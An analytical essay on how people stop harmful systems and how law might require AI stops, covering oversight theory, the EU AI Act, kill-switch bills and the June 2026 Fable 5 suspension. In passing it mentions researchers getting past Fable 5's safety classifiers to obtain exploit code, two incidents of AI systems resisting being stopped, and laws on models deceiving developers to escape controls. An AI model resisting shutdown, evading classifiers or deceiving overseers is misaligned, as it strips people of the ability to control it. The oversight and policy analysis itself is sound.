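Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a 40-year-old man fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The machinery caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. Perez describes surveillance video in which riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Two briefly pulled at him and moved on, and the first call for help came after about 20 minutes. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5.21, and the man died ten days later.

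The riders needed neither permission nor technical knowledge to press the button. Some may have wrongly thought he was drunk or asleep, and others may have assumed that someone else had already called for help. The two who pulled at him clearly saw that he needed help, but apparently either did not think of the button or did not want to use it.

Such widespread inaction is not typical. Perez cites a study of security footage from several countries, which found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Bystanders may have been readier to act partly because a fight is easier to recognise as an emergency than a man lying on an escalator.

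On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. This time the rider ahead of her pressed the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and she escaped with a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at no more than about two minutes. Between the two accidents, the transit agency had run a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. The campaign may well have helped, and so may the news coverage of the death or the presence of a rider just in front of the woman. Two accidents are too few to show which made the difference.

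The other case involves experts with an explicit duty. An airliner coming in to land has to be at the right speed and on the right path by a set height. If it isn't, the approach is "unstable" and the pilots are supposed to perform a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away to try again. The non-profit Flight Safety Foundation found in 2017 that only about 3% of unstable approaches ended in a go-around. Perez uses this figure as an example of people not using a stop they have.

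These pilots know how to fly a go-around, have the authority to order one and have numerical limits for when to do so. Lack of expertise is therefore a poor explanation for the other 97%. Pilots probably learn from experience to continue, since nearly all unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 led to a crash and that a pilot flew one every month. She could expect to continue for more than 800 years before crashing, and each uneventful landing would make the rule seem less necessary to her.

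Pressure from other people may add to this. A go-around delays the passengers, burns fuel and can leave the pilots having to explain their decision, and a junior pilot may hesitate to challenge a captain who wants to land. Some pilots may also think the limits are too strict. A go-around has its own risks, so not every pilot who breaks the rule is making the flight more dangerous. But if trained professionals follow a clear duty to stop only about 3% of the time, a vaguer duty on the overseers of AI systems will need enforcement. According to Perez, aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

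In the 737 MAX and Knight Capital failures, the people involved knew that something was wrong but did not work out what to switch off. Better information would have helped them much more than it would have helped the pilots on unstable approaches, who already had the information they needed.

### AI incidents that nobody stopped

Perez has made the only large attempt to count how often people stop harmful AI systems. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, and had two AI models independently classify 1,400 incidents. He then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. The remaining 1,213 divide as follows.

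| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| The technology for a stop existed, but not the authority to use or require it | 506 |
| Nobody had built the technology that a stop would have needed | 126 |

In total, 972 incidents, or 80%, had no stop. When a stop was available, someone used it in roughly two cases out of five.

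Perez counts a stop as available if anyone could have activated it, including a regulator or court with the legal power to do so. The 340 unused stops therefore do not all represent a person who ignored a button. The figures also do not show why nobody acted. Some of those with the power may not have known about the harm, while others may have known and preferred to let the system run.

Lack of authority was a more common obstacle in Perez's coding. His main example is COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, and defendants challenged it in court, but neither the courts that heard the challenges nor anyone else halted it. More vigilant users would not have solved this problem. However, the finding that lack of authority was more common depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez classed deepfakes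 and similar content spread through online platforms as cases of missing legal authority, although he accepts that platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance. Giving that difficulty more weight would move many of these cases into the technical group.

Only 32 of the 241 stops that occurred were built-in technical stops. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34. Most of these stops came from institutions with time to deliberate rather than from an overseer monitoring the system.

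More independent systems were stopped somewhat more often. The rate was 18% for systems that only produced an output, 23% for those that assisted a human decision and 32% for those that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision. People may watch independent systems more closely, or such systems may cause harm that is harder to overlook. Perez treats this result with caution because his two coders often disagreed about how independent a system was. He found only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped, so resistance explains very few of the failures so far.

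The 80% figure does not show how often people fail to stop harmful AI systems, because the database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to make the news. The database also over-represents recent and visible harms, and half of its incidents date from 2024 or later.

Using AI models to code the incidents adds further uncertainty. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Adjusted for chance, their agreement on feasibility was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez settled the disagreements under rules he had fixed in advance, and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five.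 He reports that the overall pattern holds if he keeps only the incidents on which the models agreed.

Some of the categories are also hard to apply consistently. Perez does not count a company's withdrawal of a system as a stop if the harm is already complete, so he records no stop for a security robot that ran into a child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016, although the mall took its robots off patrol within days. Yet he counts Uber's suspension of its test programme after the death in Tempe.

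It is similarly hard to separate unused stops from missing ones. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry trailer that its cameras had failed to distinguish from the bright sky, killing the driver. Perez classifies this as a case of missing technology because no existing system could have detected the trailer in time. But the driver had a brake pedal, and Perez defines a stop as available when someone could activate it. If he had treated drivers' brakes as available stops, some of the 126 cases of missing technology would have been counted among the 340 in which nobody used the stop they had.

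## Does authority to stop without the ability to judge count as oversight?

Suppose the benefits clerk can halt any nightly run of the system but cannot tell which runs are harmful. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, so it matters whether her power to stop the system counts as oversight. If it does, a provider can comply by fitting a stop button. Otherwise, a provider may have no lawful way to sell a high-risk system whose work nobody can check.

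Scholars disagree about whether authority to stop a system counts as oversight when the overseer cannot judge its outputs, partly because they want different things from oversight. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein (2026) describes several goals for oversight found in the literature: improving the system's performance, bringing human agency into decisions because people value it in itself, and settling who is responsible. Goldenfein adds that it is hard to show that oversight achieves these goals, or how valuable it is to achieve them.

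### Knowing when to act

The strictest answer comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that an overseer is effective only if she has all of the following:

- causal power, meaning that she can change what the system does or what comes of it;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to see what to do and when;
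- self-control, which she would lack if she were exhausted, or if the job were so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk and takes proper account of other people's interests.

The clerk has a working button, is alert and wants to protect claimants, but she lacks epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can reliably prevent harm only if she knows that it is coming and which action would prevent it. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which stopping runs at random never does better than the better of always running the system and never running it.

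Even the overseer's causal power needs checking. Sterz and colleagues call a stop a "pseudo-option" if the button is broken or if the organisation ignores what she does. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing series from the EU's data protection supervisor, similarly treats it only as an assumption that operators have the authority to decide and a proper means of overriding the system.

Epistemic access is easier to get than it sounds, though. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose. In one of their examples, an overseer sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop by reflex. She may not know whether the robot's welds are any good. So someone who cannot judge a system's outputs can still be an effective overseer against dangers she recognises in some other way. The clerk would gain some epistemic access if her office told her to halt the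 system whenever complaints reached 20 a week.

But a trigger is not enough, because the condition also requires the overseer to know what intervening will do. The firefighters at Lac-Mégantic had an excellent trigger but did not know what shutting down the locomotive would do, so by this standard their oversight failed.

Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight fits a rule-following overseer better. They define it as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. A limit of 20 complaints is an established criterion, so a clerk who applies it is overseeing the system, and she does so effectively if fewer people wrongly lose their benefits.

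Their definition also lets several people or organisations share the work, whereas the one from Sterz and colleagues is about a single person, though Sterz and colleagues think their account of responsibility could be adapted to groups. This matters if the clerk can stop the system and a specialist down the corridor has the knowledge to judge its outputs. Neither is much of an overseer alone, but together they could oversee the system well if the specialist can reach the clerk in time. The EU's trading rules use a similar arrangement, keeping compliance staff in continuous contact with people who understand the algorithms.

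### A check that only gives permission

An overseer who cannot judge a system's outputs may be worse than none, because having an overseer can permit uses that would otherwise be restricted. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents, most of them laws, bills or official guidance. Many allow an algorithm to be used only if a person is involved. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews them. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a person can take a decision outside the restriction.

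According to Green, the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably do what human oversight policies ask of them. The oversight requirement then protects nobody, yet an agency that meets it may still use the system. Green concludes that these policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm their systems cause.

As the clerk's figures showed, random stops can make a harmful system slightly less harmful without making it worth using. So a rule that permits such a system as long as somebody can stop it would do more harm than a ban.

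Green's evidence concerns a narrower task than hers. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score. Halting a whole system when complaints pile up is a different task, and people may be better at it. Sterz and colleagues also take a less bleak view of the research, calling the results mixed and pointing to studies in which operators did find a machine's errors.

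A case from Michigan supports both sides. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how the state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. An audit later found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases that a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so review may not explain the whole gap. Still, even a poor check seems to have spared many people a false accusation. But an agency with this kind of review could claim human oversight and still be wrong in nearly half of the cases its staff reviewed.

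Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight it proposes works, and to wait until the public had reviewed and approved the case before starting. Green does not want governments to drop human oversight. The proposal answers the objection about Michigan quite well, because an agency with evidence that its reviewers helped could present it. The clerk's employer would have to show that she stops harmful runs more readily than harmless ones, which it could not do if she presses the button blindly.

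Green's claim about false security is harder to establish than the claim about human performance. The policies show that a human check can make an algorithm permissible, but not how many agencies would have held back without such a check.

### Who takes the blame

If the system wrongly cuts off a thousand claimants, people will ask why the clerk did not stop it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator nearest an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the people who built, bought or deployed it.

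Crootof and colleagues give the example of the US destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system had proved unreliable, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer steering between stations without realising it. The Navy charged him with homicide. When Crootof and colleagues wrote, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences.

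The captain had full authority over the ship but did not understand what his choice of mode would do. Crootof and colleagues think that responsibility can legitimately fall on a person who has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The clerk has only the power and perhaps the time. Sterz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because the causal power, epistemic access and self-control in their definition are also their conditions for moral responsibility. Under these conditions, if the clerk lacks epistemic access, she is not morally responsible for the harm, even if her contract makes her responsible.

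People in such a position may sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those with one. The clerk's case is more awkward because her button gives her a real but uninformed choice every night, so outsiders would probably find it easy to say that she could have pressed it.

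A legislature could address unfair blame by protecting overseers from liability while letting them keep the power to stop the system. That would be fairer to the clerk, but it would not settle whether she protects anyone. Blame also affects how people use a stop. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who have to file a report after overriding a system may leave it alone when they expect to have trouble explaining their decision. An overseer who cannot judge outputs will nearly always have that trouble, so she may learn never to stop the system.

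### The overseer as a last safeguard

A more favourable view is that the clerk is a backup for other safeguards and was never supposed to catch ordinary mistakes. The legal scholar Melanie Fink, quoted by Perez, reads Article 14(2) as treating the human overseer as a "fail safe". The European Commission's text of that paragraph supports her reading, since it aims oversight particularly at risks that "persist despite" the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as testing, accuracy and cybersecurity. Crootof and colleagues call this a resilience role, in which a person takes over from a machine that breaks down or shuts off one that is malfunctioning.

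The authority to stop a system can be useful even if it goes unused for years, as a fire extinguisher is. An overseer might miss every subtle error and still justify her post by stopping the system on the one night when it is about to cut off everybody in the city, a failure she could recognise with no training.

But a last safeguard is harder to operate well when it is rarely used. Suppose better testing cuts harmful runs from one in 100 to one in 10,000, and each harmful run still loses 50. The clerk's hit rate must now be about 200 times her false-alarm rate, instead of twice. If she still catches 60% of harmful runs, she can stop only about 0.3% of harmless ones, down from 5%. The ratio falls back to two only if the remaining harmful runs each lose a hundred times as much.

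A backstop therefore suits large failures whose signs almost never appear on a normal night, such as an order to cut off everybody. A vague feeling of unease doesn't qualify, because people also have it on normal nights. Bainbridge thought people could not watch attentively for such rare signs for more than half an hour, so someone who waits years for one would need an alarm.

It is also hard to tell a good backstop from a useless one. An office would see the same ten quiet years whether the clerk was ready to act or her button had come loose from its wire in the first week. Drills could show whether the button works and whether she presses it when someone stages an obvious failure, but they would provide little evidence about failures that nobody thought to stage.

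According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), Fink distinguishes an engineer who helps train a system, a civil servant who reviews individual outputs and "someone who can press stop", and says that each role demands something very different of the person. She organises the Act's requirements around the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system and working environment. An overseer with authority alone would fall short on comprehension. Fink also warns against using a human overseer as an excuse to weaken other safeguards. This is a serious risk for the fail-safe reading, because the clerk can be a reasonable last safeguard only if others come before her.

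So calling the overseer a fail-safe describes her place among the safeguards, but she still needs some knowledge of the system. The rest of Article 14 supports this reading, since it requires providers to help overseers understand the system and interpret its output. A provider could argue that the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" lets it do less where the overseer is only a fail-safe. That argument seems reasonable if anyone can see when the system fails, but weak if its failures are easily mistaken for good work.

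### Someone to answer for the decision

Crootof and colleagues note that a regulator may want a person involved to serve values other than accuracy, even if the system performs worse as a result. The person might give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, take responsibility or slow the system down.

According to *Better together* (2025), a report adopted by the European Parliament in 2021 insisted that people must always be able to exert "meaningful human control" over AI-enabled weapons. The paper links this control to the proper allocation of human responsibility. If a weapon kills civilians, someone should have to answer for it, even if the weapon makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would.

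The best-known analysis of "meaningful human control", published in 2018 by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Under "tracing", it must be possible to trace the system's actions to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

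Neither condition requires a person standing by to stop the system. A well-designed system might be under meaningful human control with nobody watching it, because it responds to the right reasons and its designer understands it. The clerk's blind stops add almost no control. They do not make the system respond to reasons, since she presses the button as often on good nights as on bad ones, and nobody can trace the system's decisions to her understanding, because she does not understand it.

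An overseer who cannot judge a system's outputs could still help the people it affects by hearing them. Fink thinks that people are not great at checking an algorithm's accuracy but can give those affected an "ear", a hearing to which they are entitled. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, demands more of courts and public bodies, arguing that people facing prison or the loss of benefits are owed a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what that loss means. Citing an American case, *Morgan v. United States*, it adds that whoever hears the case must also decide it, so people who only gather information for a machine are not enough.

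Suppose a claimant tells the clerk that she missed an appointment because her mother was dying. The clerk doesn't know how the system weighs missed appointments, but she understands the explanation and can hold the decision until someone reviews it. Without that authority, she could only offer sympathy. But she is no longer using her veto blindly, because the claimant has told her something relevant to the case.

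If she halted decisions without listening to anyone, she would have no reason to give. She might invent one afterwards, and the claimant might feel better for it. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. Involving a person might therefore make a decision more acceptable without making it better justified. This effect is a reason for suspicion because it would help an agency that wanted to silence complaints as much as one that deserved trust.

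A veto can also preserve the option to reconsider. If every refusal waits a week before taking effect, claimants have time to object, even if nobody understands the refusals. But a timer could impose that delay as well as the clerk could, without arbitrarily treating some claimants differently from others.

The case for authority without expertise is probably strongest when the decision is about a whole programme. A government minister cannot check the engineering of a bridge or the chemistry of a vaccine, yet voters hold her responsible for the programme and she can end it. Similarly, a town council might stop using an AI system because residents do not want a machine doing that work, however well it does it. The council needs to know what the system is for and what residents want, but it does not have to judge the system's outputs. To find out whether the system was working properly, it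 would need experts.

### Stops that need no overseer

Perez thinks oversight is the wrong starting point for a law on stopping AI. He calls a stop narrower than oversight because it operates only when ordinary safeguards have failed, while oversight includes continuous supervision. He also calls it broader because it need not involve a human. For example, some aircraft have certified flight-control systems that override the pilots to keep the plane within safe limits. A law that starts from oversight requires a person where, in Perez's view, the person is the least reliable part of the system, and it does not cover machines that stop themselves.

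This is persuasive wherever a sensor can detect the danger sooner than a person can, as with a chemical plant's automatic trip. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX is a counterexample, although it was an automatic control system rather than a stop. It worked against the pilots, and the captain on the flight from Denpasar had to disable it. An automatic stop can similarly go wrong by acting on a bad sensor reading or shutting down something people depend on. Someone then has to be able to overrule it, and someone has to decide when the system may start again.

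Perez can accept all of this, because he does not want to remove people from every stop. His framework concerns who may stop a system and whose knowledge counts. In his study of AI incidents, most stops came from institutions and few from mechanisms built into the system. That is good evidence that the law should not focus only on the person watching the screen, but much weaker evidence that stops should bypass people, since people run those institutions.

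Perez's dispute with the oversight literature is also partly about words. Gaube and colleagues would count a compliance officer who acts on patients' complaints as an overseer, and Perez might describe the same officer as an institution with the authority to stop. They differ over a fully automatic stop, because Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a human activity. Article 14 likewise requires oversight by people. A system with an excellent automatic stop but no competent overseer could therefore break the law even if it were safer than its rivals.

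### Three cases

If a warehouse robot starts driving into the shelves, any worker can see that it should stop. If it halts safely when she presses the button, she meets all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. A last safeguard also works best against this kind of failure, and Green's evidence about people who check individual predictions hardly applies. Perez could still object that a collision sensor would act sooner than a worker, who might walk past as the riders did at Davis station. An employer could answer him by fitting the sensor and keeping the button.

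The clerk is in a far worse position if the benefits system has always wrongly refused people with irregular earnings. The numbers of complaints and refusals are normal, and each letter looks reasonable. She lacks epistemic access, and her last safeguard never operates because nothing looks like an emergency. An automatic stop would not help either, since nobody has specified what it should measure. Green's warning fully applies here, because the office can tell a court that a human was able to intervene every night.

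The hearing that Fink recommends might help in this case. If the clerk listened to twenty refused claimants, she might notice that most of them did irregular work, and she could then ask for an investigation. The hearing, though meant to respect people, would then have improved the system's accuracy. This would depend on the claimants coming forward, and many of them expect a refusal.

Suppose software that plans cancer treatment outperforms every available human, curing 750 of every 1,000 patients where the best specialists would cure 700. An overseer who cannot judge its plans rejects one in ten at random and hands those patients to the specialists. The hospital then cures 745 patients, five fewer than it would without her veto, and nobody can identify the five who would otherwise have been cured.

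Sterz and colleagues mention a similar irony, that people end up overseeing the systems meant to overcome their imperfections. By their definition, she is not effective against bad treatment plans. She could still be effective against a dose above a fixed limit or a plan filed under the wrong patient's name, because she can recognise these errors without being a better doctor than the system.

Green's approach has an uncomfortable result in this case. Green wants governments to show that human oversight works before they bring an algorithm into human decisions, and does not want them to rely on the algorithm alone. If a public hospital could not show that anyone could oversee the software, it would apparently have to stay with its specialists and cure 50 fewer patients in every thousand. Green might reply that the hospital should first have to prove the figure of 750, because vendors have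 often promised such results and failed to deliver them. That is a good reply if the figure comes from a vendor's brochure, but not if it comes from a well-run trial.

Someone who values answerability could accept the loss of five patients to keep a person in charge, but this overseer provides very little answerability. She cannot explain why she rejected a plan, and a patient who asked why he got the worse treatment would have to be told that it was chance. If the hospital let patients choose between the software and a specialist, it would be leaving the decision to people for a much better reason.

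### Disagreements about facts and about purposes

Research could settle several of these disputes. Studies could measure how often overseers catch what they are meant to catch, and whether a person who intervenes once in five years is still alert when needed. Green's claim about false security depends on what agencies would do if a human check no longer made a system permissible, which researchers could study by comparing places with different rules. Engineers can test whether an automatic stop works better than a person for a particular hazard.

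No experiment could show whether it is worth giving up five cures in a thousand to have someone accountable for the treatment. Sterz and colleagues chose risk reduction as the purpose of oversight, and they accept that someone who started from accountability or human autonomy might define effectiveness differently. *Don't blame me* similarly links the design of oversight to its aim. Overseers need knowledge and a real chance to change what happens if the aim is to prevent ethically bad outcomes, but limits on either may matter less if the aim is mainly better performance.

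Agreeing on the purpose of oversight would not justify a veto by someone who cannot judge the system's outputs. Such a veto reduces harm no more than always stopping the outputs or always allowing them, whichever is better. It also gives nobody a reason for a decision, and a timer can impose delays more fairly. A council that ends a programme its residents dislike has a good claim to its authority, but it is deciding whether to have the system at all, which is not the clerk's job.

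The AI Act partly settles the purpose of oversight. Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so a stop button that only reassured people would not be enough. But accuracy is not the only concern, because fundamental rights can include the right to a hearing. A clerk with a stop button, a complaint threshold for pressing it and time to listen to claimants could therefore be part of effective oversight even if she could not judge an output. If she had only the button, it would be hard to identify anything she was overseeing.

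## How could a duty to stop be written so that it still protects people?

An overseer who cannot judge a system's outputs needs another way to know when to stop it. A duty to stop could specify what should trigger a stop, but most existing rules let the company that runs or sells the system decide when to stop it.

Under the AI Act, the deployer itself judges whether it has reason to suspend a high-risk system, and it relies on the provider's instructions to know what to watch for. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger. He points out that the duty covers risks that remain even when the deployer follows the instructions, yet the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find them. The provider and the deployer usually also have a financial reason to keep the system running.

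National market surveillance authorities can also act, but only after they find a problem. If an authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act, it must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days.

### Who decides that it is time to stop

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding rule on stopping. Only three of those apply to a system already in operation: the AI Act, a Korean law from 2020 and Vietnam's AI law of 2025. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Counting those thirteen as one would raise the share with a binding rule from about 18% to 25%, which is still low.

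| Rule or bill | Trigger | Who decides that it has occurred | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Reason to consider that the system may present a risk | Deployer | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to life or body | Head of any central government agency | In force |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Serious incident | Developer or provider; the state can also order a stop | In force since March 2026 |
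| California's S.B. 1047 | Conditions the developer states in advance | Developer | Vetoed in 2024 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | An incident of a defined kind | Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced in July 2026 |

Korea's law takes the decision away from the company. An agency head can order a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown", and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the law only lets a minister recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use one it never installed. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government. The power would not help people who wrongly lose their benefits, since it covers only harm to life or body.

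Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete national law in assigning responsibility for stopping an AI system, but the duty to stop applies mainly after an incident has happened. A transitional rule also lets the state suspend a system that it determines poses a risk of serious harm, but only if the system was running before the law took effect. This power lasts 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, so it fully expires in September 2027.

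The American bill would cover developers that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. They would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and could pay up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, describes the power as applying to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Perez reads the bill more narrowly, as allowing an order only after an incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Congress had not passed the bill when Perez wrote in October 2026, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless passed by then.

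### The June 2026 directive

Giving the decision to a government removes the company's conflict of interest, but the government still needs evidence and a standard for judging it. In June 2026 the US government stopped two of the most capable AI models in the world without publishing evidence or a standard.

The models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were the same system, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations. Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with things like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got past these safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

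The government's order to bar foreign nationals arrived on 12 June, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had described its evidence only verbally. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the bypass. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them.

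Weak evidence can justify a stop if the possible harm is large enough. If losing the models for 19 days had done 1 unit of harm and a major cyberattack would have done 1,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the stop would prevent the attack would have been enough. But that chance is low if an attacker can simply use another model. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its small and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. This is a good argument against the stop, though it comes from the company that had the most to lose, and it covers only the technique in Amazon's report. The government never published a specific finding that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

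The order's legal basis was also a poor fit. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to every foreign national. It was also unclear whether answering someone's question counts as exporting a model. Critics objected to the process too. CEPA, a think tank, noted that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* asked who should be able to issue such an order and on what evidence, ten days after the White House had chosen a voluntary system of reviews.

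The return was more orderly. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and government researchers tested it. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 came back for everyone on 1 July. Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

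It was sensible to start with a few trusted users and test the repair before a full release. But nobody had said in June what Anthropic would have to do to get its models back, so the two sides had to work that out while the models were unavailable.

Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since proposed a scale for rating such bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily someone could find the technique. A government could use a scale like this to decide when to act. But the companies would be writing the standard for stopping their own products, so a government that adopted it should at least set the scores that require a stop.

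### Naming the trigger

Many deployers could follow a duty with specific triggers even if they could not judge a single output. For the benefits office, it might read:

*Suspend the system within one working day if complaints reach 20 in a week, if a run cuts off more than 3% of claimants, or if the system gets ten or more of 500 test cases wrong. Suspend it also if there is any other reason to consider that it presents a risk.*

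The office would no longer have to decide whether 20 complaints were enough reason to stop. The last sentence keeps the general duty, so an office with clear evidence of harm could not defend itself by saying it had received only 19 complaints.

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading already require firms to set numerical limits in advance. AI laws have come closer to defining triggers than to requiring a stop when one occurs. California and New York define a "critical safety incident" fairly precisely, including cases where a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. But the developer only has to report the incident, and Perez notes that neither state tells the office receiving the report what to do with it.

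The PAUSE Act, a failed California bill, would have tied the duty to stop to a specific trigger. If someone talking to a companion chatbot showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator working for the company had reviewed the signs.

Setting the limits takes expertise, and whoever sets them has a lot of power. With a limit of 20 complaints a week, the benefits office would usually catch the earlier fault, which doubled complaints from ten to 20, within two weeks. If the provider set the limit at 30, the same fault would last about 46 weeks on average, and more than 1,800 people would lose their money. The higher limit might look reasonable to a manager who had not done this calculation. A regulator could require the provider to show how long each limit would take to catch a fault of a given size. Checking that requires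 a statistician, but not someone who can judge benefit decisions.

Legislators cannot choose these numbers for every product, so they would have to come from the instructions for use, official guidelines or technical standards. The EU's guidelines do not yet provide them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk, leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines, and will not be binding. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system remains high-risk under the drafts even if a human is involved, because the Act requires human oversight of such systems. A company therefore cannot avoid the Act by appointing a nominal overseer, which was Green's worry about other laws.

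A European standard on human oversight is also in draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the listing by Germany's standards body, describes terms, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. Such a standard could explain how to choose a trigger, but it is unlikely to set the number of complaints at which a benefits office must stop using a system. Changing it may also take time. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, decided to speed up work on AI by skipping the formal vote on a draft that does well in public consultation. They would deal with the comments in the next version, so anyone who thinks the draft is too vague about stopping may have to wait for that version.

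Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that postponing the high-risk duties has only given the EU more time. Regulators could use some of that time to measure the normal rates of complaints and errors, because without them any threshold for stopping a system will be a guess.

### Permission that runs out

A system normally runs until someone finds a reason to stop it. The law could reverse this by permitting a deployer to run a system for, say, six months, after which the deployer would have to stop it unless someone found good reason to renew the permission.

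Perez discusses a technical version, in which the processors that run an AI model would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renewed their licence. He thinks this would partly solve the problem of the self-judging trigger, because a company could no longer keep a system running just by failing to notice a problem. How well it worked would depend on who decided on renewal and what evidence they had. The law could get much of the same benefit from an ordinary permit that needs regular renewal, much as many countries require regular inspections of cars.

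Suppose each review has an independent 60% chance of detecting a faulty system. A fault that begins at a random moment will last 14 months on average if reviews are yearly, and three and a half months if they are quarterly. But if each review also wrongly rejects 5% of sound systems, quarterly reviews will stop about 19% of sound systems over a year, compared with 5% for a yearly review.

This remedy suits systems whose overseers lack time, because a reviewer can spend weeks on evidence that an overseer would have only moments to assess. It helps much less if no human has the expertise. Reviewers would then have to rely on evidence such as complaints and incidents, and if that revealed no problems, they would probably renew every time. More frequent reviews would not help if the reviewers kept missing the fault for the same reason.

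Letting a permit expire can also be dangerous. Software that ranks emergency calls should not shut off because an official was late renewing its permit. When the permit lapses, a planned handover to human dispatchers should begin, with enough notice to bring them in.

### Protecting people who press the button

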